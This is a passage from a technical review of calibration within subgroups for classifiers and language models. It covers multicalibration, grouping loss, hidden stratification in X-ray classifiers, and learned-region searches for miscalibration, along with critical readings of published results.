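| Neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
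| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall, such as small neural networks, tended to be fairly well calibrated in every group, and correction rarely improved them. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Training with a suitable loss reduces the error, and each multicalibration shift would reduce it further, so a model flexible enough to make such shifts itself should have few left to make after training. Models that were badly calibrated, such as naive Bayes (which treats the inputs as independent), gained a lot, but isotonic regression gave them most of the same benefit.

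The medical survey has only about 10,000 cases, so chance probably accounts for part of the neural network's 0.086, and no correction can remove that part. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm has identical results on the survey for all six types of model, including the accuracy of 83.5%. The best setting probably gave all the training data to the correction step, so that it built a new classifier instead of repairing the old one.

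Multicalibration helped more on images and text, where it lowered the worst group's error in five of six experiments. For a model that detects cancer in tissue slides, that error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six. It did better than multicalibration on the online comments, which suggests that most of the groups' errors were in the same direction. It helped much less than multicalibration on the Amazon reviews, so the groups there probably needed different corrections.

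In theory, multicalibration never lowers accuracy much, but the cases set aside for correction can't be used to train the model. For neural networks on mortgage data, the setting that most reduced the worst group's error lowered accuracy by about 2%. The algorithms were also sensitive to their settings, and trying the options on 100,000 cases took one to two hours. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and then checking the worst group. Their language models had at most 90 million parameters, far fewer than current ones, and every task had two categories, so the results are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

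### Reasoning traces as groups

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, applied multicalibration to Qwen3-8B, a newer language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They started with a score estimating the probability that each answer was correct, then corrected it using groups based on the question's topic and groups based on yes-or-no questions about the written reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step. A second language model assigned each answer to these groups. The rules for the groups don't refer to the correct answer, so the groups are valid slices.

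The two kinds of group reveal different errors. After correction by topic alone, scores between 70% and 80% on computer-security questions looked right, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But when the reasoning included several plausible answers, accuracy was only 50.0%, a signed error of −0.26. For the other 53 answers, it was 90.6%, a signed error of +0.14. Given these figures, the first set must contain only about 34 answers, but its error is still about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

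Fedorova and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions. Adding the reasoning groups to the topic groups lowered the Brier score on new answers by between 4.5% and 15.0%. On MMLU, it fell from 0.127 to 0.112. Calibration within topics stayed about the same. Using the reasoning groups alone, without any topic information, improved calibration within topics on all four sets compared with a single correction for all answers. The model evidently makes similar mistakes across subjects. When its reasoning expressed doubt, a score of 90% or more tended to be too high whatever the question was about.

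### Correcting with incomplete labels

Multicalibration requires many known outcomes, which can be expensive to obtain. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to do it with less outcome information. In one of their settings, the analyst has a sample of confirmed positive cases, a sample of cases with unknown outcomes, and the overall rate of positives.

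Suppose 10% of all patients have a disease, and 30% of the confirmed patients fall in a particular cell. Then 3% of all patients have the disease and belong to that cell. If the cell makes up 20% of the population and its average confidence is 0.20, the classifier predicts that this figure is 4%. The signed error in the cell is therefore (0.03 − 0.04)/0.20, or −0.05, which the analyst can calculate without a complete set of labels. But the result depends heavily on the overall disease rate. If that rate is 12% and the other figures stay the same, the error is −0.02.

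Futami and Ishida built a correction algorithm on this idea and tested it on four of Hansen and colleagues' tabular datasets, as well as on celebrity photographs and online comments. They used a fixed list of subgroups and confidence bins for each dataset. Error estimates from incomplete labels were mostly close to those from full labels, except in a setting that relied on a second model's probabilities. Classifiers trained on incomplete labels started out worse calibrated and had more to gain from correction than those trained on full labels, which often needed little. On the photographs and comments, correction with incomplete labels lowered both the ECE and the worst error in any cell without a large loss of accuracy. A simple global rule with two parameters often did about as well. The researchers created the incomplete labels by hiding known ones, so their algorithm had more reliable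 background rates than a hospital might have.

### Groups outside the family

The guarantee covers only the groups in the family. With "chemistry" and "Swahili", the algorithm also happened to repair their overlap, but this isn't guaranteed. In the earlier example of two clinics and two scanners, the algorithm would find nothing to correct if the family contained only single attributes, so someone has to add the combinations of clinic and scanner.

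Feng and colleagues' test doesn't need a list of groups, but it can find only what its error models can learn from the variables they are given. Their hospital audit used demographic variables and the predicted risk. If the risk model had been wrong only about patients with one diagnosis, the audit would probably have missed it, unless those patients also differed in age or another of these variables.

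Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention that the family could, in principle, include every group that a reasonably small computer program can identify. The logarithm in their formula keeps the amount of data needed from growing too large, but searching for the worst group would be infeasible. They also point out that no family helps if the data lack the relevant information. If a lender records only applicants' community, no rule can separate those who will repay from those who won't.

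For text and images, it is often unclear which groups the family should contain. In Fedorova and colleagues' method, people read samples of the model's reasoning and decide which questions to ask about it. Methods that learn the regions from the data don't need these questions, but the analyst still has to choose how to represent the inputs and what kinds of region the method can find.

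## Inputs with the same confidence but different reliability

Before searching for hidden regions, it helps to know how much error they could contain. Grouping loss measures this. It is the variance of the true probability among inputs that have the same confidence:

$$\mathrm{GL}(p)=\operatorname{Var}\bigl[\,P(Y=1\mid X)\;\big|\;f(X)=p\,\bigr]$$

In the two-slice example, every answer has a confidence of 0.80 and the true rates are 0.90 and 0.70. Each rate is 0.10 from the average, so the grouping loss is 0.10², or 0.01. Subtracting the shared confidence from every true probability doesn't change the variance, so grouping loss is also the variance of the miscalibration field δ(x) at a given confidence.

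### Splitting the squared error

Let Q be the true probability P(Y = 1 | X), S the confidence f(X), and C the true frequency at that confidence, P(Y = 1 | S). The error on one case is the sum of three differences:

$$Y-S=(Y-Q)+(Q-C)+(C-S)$$

Squaring this and averaging over all cases produces three squares and three cross terms, but the cross terms are zero. Y − Q averages to zero for every input, and the other two differences depend only on the input. Q − C averages to zero at every confidence level, and C − S is constant there. This leaves

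$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-S)^2]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-C)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Y-Q)^2]}_{\text{irreducible noise}}$$

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) credits this split to Kull and Flach (2015), who proposed it for a family of losses. In the earlier two-slice example, the calibration loss is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.01. The noise is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 in slice A and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in slice B, an average of 0.15. The total is 0 + 0.01 + 0.15 = 0.16, which matches the squared error computed directly as 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8². *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) shows that a recalibration rule can at best remove the calibration loss, because it uses only S.

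The boundary between grouping loss and noise depends on how fully the input determines the label. A clear photograph of a cat has only one correct label, so the classifier's answer is either right or wrong and Q is 1 or 0. If all the photographs are like this, there is no noise, and a calibrated classifier with a confidence of 0.80 has a grouping loss of 0.16, the highest possible at that confidence. In that case, a large grouping loss only means that the classifier makes mistakes. A more useful quantity is the share of the variance that someone could predict from the available information.

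### Estimating a lower limit

We cannot observe Q, but we can estimate its average over a region of similar inputs. If inputs with the same confidence have different accuracy in different regions, the variance between regions is part of the grouping loss. This variance gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss because it leaves out the variance within each region.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues turn this into a procedure. They sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and represent each input by the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. They train a decision tree on one part of the data to divide each bin into regions whose accuracy differs as much as possible. They then measure the accuracy of those regions on the other part, so the regions are pre-specified slices even though an algorithm chose them.

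The raw variance between regions is too high, partly because chance makes their measured accuracies differ. Suppose a bin has 200 test cases in two regions of 100, and the classifier gets 85 right in one region and 75 in the other. The variance between the two accuracies is 0.05², or 0.0025. If both regions had a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0008 on average. Subtracting this leaves about 0.0017.

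Second, a bin contains a range of confidences, and cases with higher confidence should be right more often. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's scores were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, putting them all in one bin would create an apparent grouping loss of about 0.02. With 15 equal-width bins between 0 and 1, the effect is about 0.0004 per bin. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate this effect from a smooth calibration curve and subtract it too.

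In simulations with a known grouping loss, the corrected estimate came close to the true value when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected one was much too high. The researchers suggest about a dozen cases per region, because the estimate fails if a region has fewer than two.

### Vision and language networks

Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimated grouping loss for 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, origami figures and other renditions of 200 of the same categories. They found the same on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs.

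The network ConvNeXt Tiny was well calibrated on ImageNet-R after isotonic regression. But when a tree split each confidence bin in two, the network was strongly overconfident in one part and underconfident in the other. Accuracy was a poor guide to this problem. ViT L-16, a vision transformer, was slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt Tiny and had less grouping loss.

In the language experiment, the BART model judged whether a question from Yahoo Answers was about a given topic. The researchers trained it on five topics and tested it on those and on five new ones. They detected grouping loss only on the new topics, and recalibration didn't remove it.

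Both experiments suggest that grouping loss is larger when the test data differ from the training data. But the absence of a detectable loss on data like the training data is weaker evidence, since the tree may have missed differences that a better method would find. ImageNet-R also mixes very different kinds of picture, so there are more differences for the tree to detect. When the researchers looked at the images, the regions seemed to reflect categories a person could have named, such as how realistic a picture was or what type of rendition it was.

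Newer vision models can have low overall calibration error on such data. *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models that match images to text descriptions. After temperature scaling, their average ECE fell to 0.05, while that of conventional ImageNet classifiers rose to 0.15. The vision–language models were also better calibrated on drawings and other renditions, and fewer than 100 labelled images were enough to calibrate them. But Tu and colleagues measured only overall ECE, which can't detect grouping loss.

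### The cost to a decision-maker

Grouping loss does no harm if it never changes a decision. Suppose a user of the two-slice model loses 3 points for accepting a wrong answer and 1 point for double-checking a right one. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of a right answer is below 0.75. The model's confidence is 0.80, so the user accepts every answer. In slice B, the user loses an average of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 points per answer by accepting, but would lose only 0.7 by checking. The difference is 0.2 points per answer in slice B, or an average of 0.1 per answer across both slices. If the threshold were 0.5, accepting every answer would be the right policy in both slices, and the grouping loss would do no harm.

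*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) uses the grouping loss, the calibrated probability and the threshold to derive bounds on the points lost this way. In the example above, the bounds are 0 and 0.12 points per answer. Grouping loss tends to reduce the score most when the calibrated probability is close to the threshold, because the true probabilities are then more likely to fall on both sides of it.

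They tested the theory with six pretrained language models on 14 hate-speech datasets, using 11 decision thresholds. For each model, they estimated how much grouping loss worsened decisions, then measured how much decisions improved when they retrained part of the model or added a second model that used the input. The estimate explained about half of the variation in the gain over isotonic regression. ECE, the Brier score and similar measures explained a tenth or less.

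More elaborate recalibration rules didn't improve on isotonic regression, which suggests that such rules couldn't improve decisions any further. Adding a second model made of boosted decision trees did improve them, but took about ten million times as much computing time. A faster method reuses the regions from the grouping-loss estimator and replaces each confidence with the observed frequency in its region and bin. It also improved on isotonic regression, but by less.

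### Differences that nobody labelled

A classifier's reliability may depend on something in an image that the image's label doesn't describe. For example, in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen scan with the condition higher than a randomly chosen scan without it 87% of the time.

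A radiologist reviewing the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat it. About 80% of the positive scans in the test set showed a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for positive cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, so the classifier was worse at finding untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Slicing by diagnosis would not have revealed the difference, because both groups had the label "pneumothorax".

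Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. They found it in hip X-rays too, where a classifier with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

These measure detection, not calibration. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would not change it. "Collapsed lung without a drain" would also be an invalid slice for a calibration test, because it is defined partly by the outcome. A calibration test would have to use all scans without a drain, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

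The researchers also tried to find such subsets automatically, by clustering the positive scans by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 84% of the scans in a low-error cluster and 17% of those in a high-error cluster, so a person looking at the two clusters could probably have spotted the cause. The method failed on X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands. The classifier for these X-rays had an AUC of 0.98 for scans showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, but each type was about as common in the low-error cluster as in the high-error one.

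The problem was that nobody had recorded the chest drain, although it is easy to name. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that failures in medical imaging don't always match the attributes developers have. This shows that the available labels can be inadequate, but not that people can't describe the relevant difference.

Some differences may be harder to name. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes subtle variations in how a machine acquires an image, which hospital records may not mention. According to the paper, clustering a network's features could also miss them, because training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label. If the last layer no longer distinguishes two scanner settings, neither clustering nor the grouping-loss estimator can separate them using that layer.

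### Groups formed from a network's features

In *Beyond Probability Partitions*, Yang, Zhan and Gan (2023) use a network's features to correct its confidence. Their method, semantic-aware grouping, adds a small layer that uses the features to assign each image to one of two groups, each with its own temperature. Training adjusts the groups and temperatures together to maximize the probability of the correct labels. The researchers then freeze the groups, refit the temperatures on separate data, and average the results over 20 such groupings. The method does not change the predicted categories.

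An experiment motivating the method turned CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, into a two-category problem by merging the first five categories into one and the last five into another. After isotonic regression, a network looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, but it was underconfident on six of the original categories as a group and overconfident on the other four. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because grouping inputs by their true category can make even a calibrated classifier look miscalibrated.

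The learned groups don't have this flaw, since the added layer uses only the image's features. Yang and colleagues tested them with nine combinations of network and dataset, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Grouping lowered ECE by a relative average of 5.03% compared with a single temperature, and 8.92% compared with a more flexible form of temperature scaling. The average absolute reductions were only about 0.001 and 0.002. The largest gain was for VGG19 on CIFAR-100, where ECE fell from 0.047 to 0.036 with the flexible method.

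The error within the learned groups is a more informative test of such a method than overall ECE. On the two-category version of CIFAR-10, the within-group error was 0.0174 with a single temperature and 0.0141 with grouping.

*Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) clusters cases by a model's internal representation, such as a network's activations or the contribution of each input variable to the prediction, and doesn't use outcomes to form the clusters. Each cluster gets its own recalibration rule, but a penalty keeps it close to the global rule so that the rules for small clusters don't fit noise. A new case gets a weighted average of the rules, with more weight on nearby clusters.

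The table compares the log loss of one global rule, the same kind of rule fitted separately to each cluster, and the same kind fitted separately to each confidence bin. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so lower values are better. The rules fitted to confidence bins can't distinguish between inputs with the same confidence.

| Data and type of rule | Global | By cluster | By confidence bin |
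|---|---|---|---|
| Six tabular datasets, Platt scaling | 0.2998 | 0.2983 | 0.3076 |
| CIFAR-100, vector scaling | 1.626 | 1.616 | 1.933 |
| CIFAR-100, temperature | 1.642 | 1.679 | 1.649 |
| ImageNet, temperature | 0.8721 | 0.8720 | 0.8690 |
| IMDB film reviews, beta calibration | 0.328 | 0.324 | 0.300 |
| Emotion in short texts, vector scaling | 0.158 | 0.157 | 0.152 |

On the tabular data, which included census, credit and hospital records, the best clustered method improved log loss by an average of 0.49% over the best global rule (95% interval 0.29% to 0.68%). The gain was small but appeared in all six datasets. On images, clustering usually made almost no difference and sometimes worsened the result. On text, fitting a rule to each confidence bin worked better than clustering, which suggests that much of the remaining error was ordinary calibration loss.

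ECE got worse by an average of 4.56% on the tabular data. Lavi and colleagues show how this can happen using an example with two equal regions, where the true rates are 70% and 30%. A model that gives every input a score of 0.5 has an ECE of zero. Moving the scores to 0.6 and 0.4 raises ECE to 0.10, although every score is now closer to the true rate. In squared error, this change removes a grouping loss of 0.04 and adds a calibration loss of 0.01.

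### Learned groups against labelled ones

An improvement on new data shows that the features contain useful information about reliability that the confidence score leaves out, but it doesn't show that human-labelled groups would have done worse than learned ones. To test that, researchers would have to correct the same model with each kind of group, using the same data and a similar number of groups.

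Neither image study did this, and many of the groups they found look like familiar categories. One of Yang and colleagues' learned groups consisted mainly of cats, deer and dogs. Another combined airplanes, ships, birds and other things often photographed against sky or water. The closest they came to a comparison with known categories was testing against Dirichlet calibration, which adjusts each category's probability using all the others. Grouping with the flexible temperature method had a lower ECE in eight of nine tests, but Dirichlet calibration has many parameters and tends to fit noise when there are many categories.

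In a dataset for predicting strokes, Lavi and colleagues' clusters were close to age bands. Their interquartile age ranges were 13–29, 39–44, 50–62 and 60–78, and the stroke rate rose from 0% in the youngest cluster to 14.9% in the oldest. A doctor might have chosen similar groups. Lavi and colleagues also compared clustering by the model's internal representation with clustering by the raw input variables. With Platt scaling, the raw variables gave about two-thirds of the improvement in log loss that the internal representation gave, so most of the benefit didn't depend on what the model had learned.

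The most direct comparison comes from a study of language models. In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) asked models roughly 10,000 questions on each of three topics: birth dates, company founders and composers. They grouped the questions by labels such as the person's nationality, or fame as measured by links from other Wikipedia pages. They also used a decision tree to group the questions by the model's internal representation of each one.

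Calibration differed widely between the labelled groups. Mistral-7B looked well calibrated on birth dates overall and for American and French people, but its confidence was badly wrong for Indian and Chinese people. Models also tended to be more overconfident about obscure people and organisations than about famous ones. At the same confidence, accuracy varied more between the learned groups than between the labelled ones, and models were underconfident on some learned groups in ways that the labelled groups didn't show.

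This comparison favours the learned groups, but it relies on diagrams, and Chen and colleagues don't report a grouping loss for each kind of group. The tree also had an advantage because they designed it to separate errors, while the labels were the ones available. Better labels, or a combination of nationality and fame, might have narrowed the difference.

The two kinds of group also overlap. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic rule to each of eight learned groups, calibration also improved within groups defined by fame and nationality, which the tree had not used. The overall benefit over a single isotonic rule varied widely. Separate rules lowered LLaMA-7B's Brier score by 20% on questions about composers, but Mistral-7B's by only 0.4% on questions about birth dates. On two sets of open-ended questions, the learned groups had no advantage over the single rule.

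## Finding miscalibrated regions in language models without given slices

Chen and colleagues' decision tree split a language model's internal representation where the model's accuracy differed most. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead train a small neural network to place inputs with similar signed errors close together. Averaging the signed errors of neighbouring inputs then estimates the miscalibration field δ(x) without a given list of slices. Across twelve language models and four datasets, more than a third of the 48 model-dataset pairs had a region that was clearly worse calibrated than the test set as a whole. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest that these regions don't match familiar human categories, but their evidence for this is much weaker.

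### Error searches and calibration searches

Most methods that search for a model's weak spots look for high error rates. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a well-known one. It represents each image as a list of numbers z, taken from a network trained to match images with text, and assumes that every image belongs to one of several slices. It then chooses the slices that maximise

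$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here S_j is slice j, y_i is the image's true label and ŷ_i is the model's prediction. Increasing γ puts more weight on grouping images by the kind of mistake the model makes and less on grouping them by appearance. A typical slice would contain pictures of empty sky that the model labels "bird".

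A region can have a high error rate without being miscalibrated, and the reverse:

| Region | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed error | High error rate | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 60% | 0.00 | Yes | No |
| Q | 0.80 | 95% | +0.15 | No | Yes |
| R | 0.85 | 60% | −0.25 | Yes | Yes |

An error search would find P and R but miss Q. Domino's slices are also unsuitable for a calibration test, because Domino uses an image's true label to assign it to a slice.

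Searches for signed miscalibration go back at least to *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016). Their method works on data with recorded attributes. It scores a subgroup by assuming that the true odds of the outcome are q times the predicted odds, then measuring how much better the best q fits the outcomes than q = 1. It searches for the highest-scoring subgroup by choosing the best set of values for one attribute at a time, with the other attributes held fixed, until the score stops rising. To allow for the size of the search, Zhang and Neill repeat it on outcomes simulated from a correct classifier.

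The search was run on 6,172 defendants scored by COMPAS, after their risk scores were converted to probabilities. The signed error was +0.12 for people with more than five earlier offences and −0.09 for people with none. After the number of earlier offences was added to the model, the search found two more groups. These were men under 25, with a signed error of +0.10, and 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose risk score was 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, with a signed error of −0.17. Nobody would have listed the second of these groups in advance, and the gaps in its list of scores suggest that the search partly fitted noise. In tests on held-out halves of several datasets, the errors kept their direction but became smaller.

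Text and images have no such table of attributes to search. *Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) therefore averages errors over inputs that have similar confidence and that a pretrained network represents similarly. For an image classifier tested on ImageNet, the overall error in the best-calibrated confidence bin was 0.006, but the average local error was 0.041. Some of that difference is noise, since the method takes the absolute value of each local average, but the paper's maps also showed the errors clustering in particular areas.

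### Learning which inputs are alike

In Luo and colleagues' method, the representation is fixed in advance, and it may place inputs with opposite errors side by side. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar learn the representation from the errors. They start from the language model's final-layer activations at the last token of the prompt, and a small network φ converts these into 128 numbers. The estimated field at an input x is then a weighted average of the signed errors r_i = y_i − f(x_i) in the training data:

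$$\hat\delta_\phi(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)},\qquad K(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The weight K is 1 for an identical representation and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ.

A good φ keeps positive and negative errors apart, so they don't cancel within a neighbourhood. Training therefore rewards a large average squared field. In the earlier two-slice example, confidence is 0.80 throughout, and the true rates are 90% in slice A and 70% in slice B. If φ mixes the slices, every local average is about zero. If it separates them, the local averages are +0.10 and −0.10, and their average square is 0.01.

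But φ could score even higher by moving every answer far away from all the others. Each local average would then be the answer's own error, either +0.20 or −0.80, and the average square would be 0.16. This arrangement has only memorised which answers were right. To discourage it, the full loss includes a penalty:

$$\mathcal L(\phi)=-\frac1n\sum_i\hat\delta_\phi(x_i)^2+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_i\bigl[\max(0,\,m_{\min}-m_i)\bigr]^2$$

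Here m_i is the sum of the weights K around input i, which acts as a count of its neighbours. The penalty applies when m_i is below m_min = 20, and λ controls the penalty's strength.

The noise in an average over m neighbours has a variance of at most 1/(4m), so with 20 neighbours its standard deviation could be as high as 0.11. The final estimates are less noisy because they average over up to 20,000 examples, while training uses batches of 1,024. Twenty neighbours in a batch correspond to about 400 among 20,000 examples, which gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.025. However, this bound applies to a fixed φ, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not prove that the learned φ recovers the true field.

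To choose σ and λ, they add the estimated field to the confidence on a separate validation set and pick the values that give the lowest Brier score. They can't use the training loss because its scale changes with both settings. The table shows this selection in the two-slice example, assuming that every new answer is next to answers from its own slice.

| Arrangement | Average squared field in training | Brier score on new answers |
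|---|---|---|
| Slices mixed | 0 | 0.16 |
| Slices separated | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Every answer isolated | 0.16 | 0.30 |

The isolated arrangement does worst on new answers because it replaces each confidence with the outcome of the nearest training example, which is either 0 or 1.

Unlike Luo and colleagues, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar don't require neighbours to have similar confidence. The activations they use also determine the model's answer probabilities, so φ can easily sort inputs by confidence. A region might therefore reflect an ordinary calibration problem. Suppose a model gives 40% of its answers with 0.95 confidence and the rest with 0.60, and is right on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. The method would mark the first group as an overconfident region. Its calibration error is 0.15 and the overall error is 0.06, so the worst-slice gap is 0.09, although one global rule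 that lowers 0.95 to 0.80 would correct all of the error.

### Tests with a known field

To test whether the method can recover a known field, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated 10,000 points in three clusters. The confidence was too low in one cluster, correct in another and too high in the third. The errors were as large as 0.23 in either direction, but they largely cancelled in the overall reliability diagram. On the 1,000 test points, the estimated field correlated at 0.95 with the true one, although the method used neither the cluster labels nor the true probabilities.

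In a second test, the error rose and fell in waves across a square. The method recovered this pattern well unless the waves were both weak and closely spaced. Across 25 combinations of wave height and spacing, choosing the settings by validation score typically gave a correlation with the true field only 0.008 below the best available. This was less reliable for the weakest waves, with errors of at most 0.05, where the shortfall was 0.41 at one spacing and 0.56 at another.

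Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the poor choices to all the settings performing about equally when the signal is weak. That can't explain these two cases, because a shortfall of 0.56 means that some settings did far better than others. A lack of data is a more likely cause. With errors this small, even a perfect correction would improve the Brier score by only about 0.001, roughly its standard error on 1,000 validation cases. MMLU-Pro, the smallest of their real datasets, has about 1,200 validation cases.

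They also compared their method with a simpler one, in which a neural network predicts each case's signed error directly. Feng and colleagues' test uses models of this kind. The comparison used only two-dimensional artificial data. The simpler method worked on widely spaced waves but failed on closely spaced ones, even with a larger network and three times as much training. Nobody has yet shown that the learned neighbourhoods are better than direct prediction on real questions.

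### Twelve language models

The main study covers three models from each of the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. All are base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had the further training that turns them into chatbots. That training can harm calibration, so the results may not carry over to the models most people use.

Three of the datasets are multiple-choice exams: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and MedMCQA, a set of medical questions. For these, confidence is the probability of the model's chosen answer. The fourth, HH-RLHF, contains prompts with two responses each and a record of which one a person preferred. The researchers randomly assigned the two responses to slots A and B and asked the model which was better. For this dataset, confidence is always the probability of A.

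"Overconfident" and "underconfident" therefore have an unusual meaning on HH-RLHF. Suppose the model gives response A a 0.20 probability of being preferred, but people prefer A in 40% of such cases. The signed error is +0.20, so the method labels the model underconfident, even though its 0.80 probability for B is too high. Swapping the two responses would reverse the sign.

For each of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar marked one region of the test set where the estimated field was below −0.05 and another where it was above +0.05. The worst slice is the region with the higher smECE. In 18 combinations, its smECE exceeded that of the whole test set by at least 0.06.

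| Dataset | Gap of at least 0.06 | Largest gap (95% interval) | Average size of those worst slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 models | 0.132 (0.116 to 0.148) | 29% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 0.124 (0.113 to 0.136) | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.110 (0.069 to 0.148) | 18% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 0.084 (0.075 to 0.095) | 40% |

In 19 of the other combinations, the interval for the gap includes zero. Some of those models were overconfident nearly everywhere, so no region stood out. The pattern depended on both the model and the data. For example, all three Llama models had a large gap on MedMCQA, while the Qwen and Gemma models had almost none.

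Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that the 18 worst slices contain 41% of the test cases on average, and elsewhere they give a median of 49.8%. Neither figure matches the sizes they list for each slice, which average 26% and never exceed 48.3%. The listed sizes also have problems, since some of their confidence intervals have no width and others don't contain the estimate. Most of the regions clearly contain more than a handful of odd cases, but their typical size is uncertain.

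The largest gap on MMLU-Pro, for the smallest Gemma model, comes from a region with 0.7% of the test set, or about eight questions. At 30% confidence, a perfectly calibrated slice of eight questions would have an average error of about 0.13 by chance alone, which is more than the reported gap.

The researchers also report that, in several model families, the field varies more in larger models. They suggest that larger models improve faster in some areas than in others. The worst-slice gap shows no such clear trend. It rises steadily with model size in only 4 of the 16 combinations of family and dataset, little more than chance would produce.

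### Checks against chance

A flexible network can find patterns in noise, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data and repeated the entire search. They did this 20 times for each of six combinations, then measured the gap using the real test outcomes. They also retrained on the original outcomes with different random seeds. The last column of the table gives the average correlation between the fields from different seeds.

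| Dataset and model | Real gap | Gap after shuffling | Correlation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 | 0.96 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 | 0.87 |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.95 |
| HH-RLHF, Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 | 0.84 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 | 0.98 |
| MedMCQA, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 | 0.81 |

The real gap is larger in every row, but the shuffled gap for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF would also pass the 0.06 cut-off. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar attribute the patterns in the shuffled data to random fluctuations. But the 20 shuffled gaps had a standard deviation of only 0.007, and random patterns would probably have varied more.

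A better explanation is that shuffling the outcomes doesn't produce a calibrated model. On HH-RLHF, response A is preferred half the time, and after shuffling this is true at every level of confidence. Cases with 0.90 confidence therefore have an average signed error of −0.40, and cases with 0.10 confidence have an average of +0.40. The search can then find two large regions just by sorting the cases by confidence. If it did that here, almost half of Qwen3-8B's real gap could be an ordinary calibration problem that a global rule would fix.

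A more suitable check would recalibrate the confidence with isotonic regression, simulate outcomes from the recalibrated probabilities, and run the search on those outcomes. The simulated data would keep the real relationship between confidence and accuracy but contain no hidden regions. The six combinations were also chosen because their fields already varied a lot, so the existing check can't measure how often the method raises a false alarm on a model without hidden regions.

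The seed check shows that the result doesn't depend much on the network's initialization, but two runs still differed on the direction of the error for 9% to 21% of test cases. All the runs used the same training data, so the check doesn't show whether a new sample of questions would produce the same regions.

The intervals in the earlier table come from bootstrapping the test cases while keeping the learned field fixed. They include the uncertainty from a limited test set but not from learning the regions, and they don't correct the upward bias of smECE in small slices. Changing the 0.05 threshold made little difference. With thresholds from 0.01 to 0.15, between 14 and 20 combinations had a gap above 0.06.

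### Using the field to correct confidence

If the regions are real, the field should help to correct the model's confidence on new questions. Simply adding it to the confidence could give a result below 0 or above 1, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a formula that can't leave that range:

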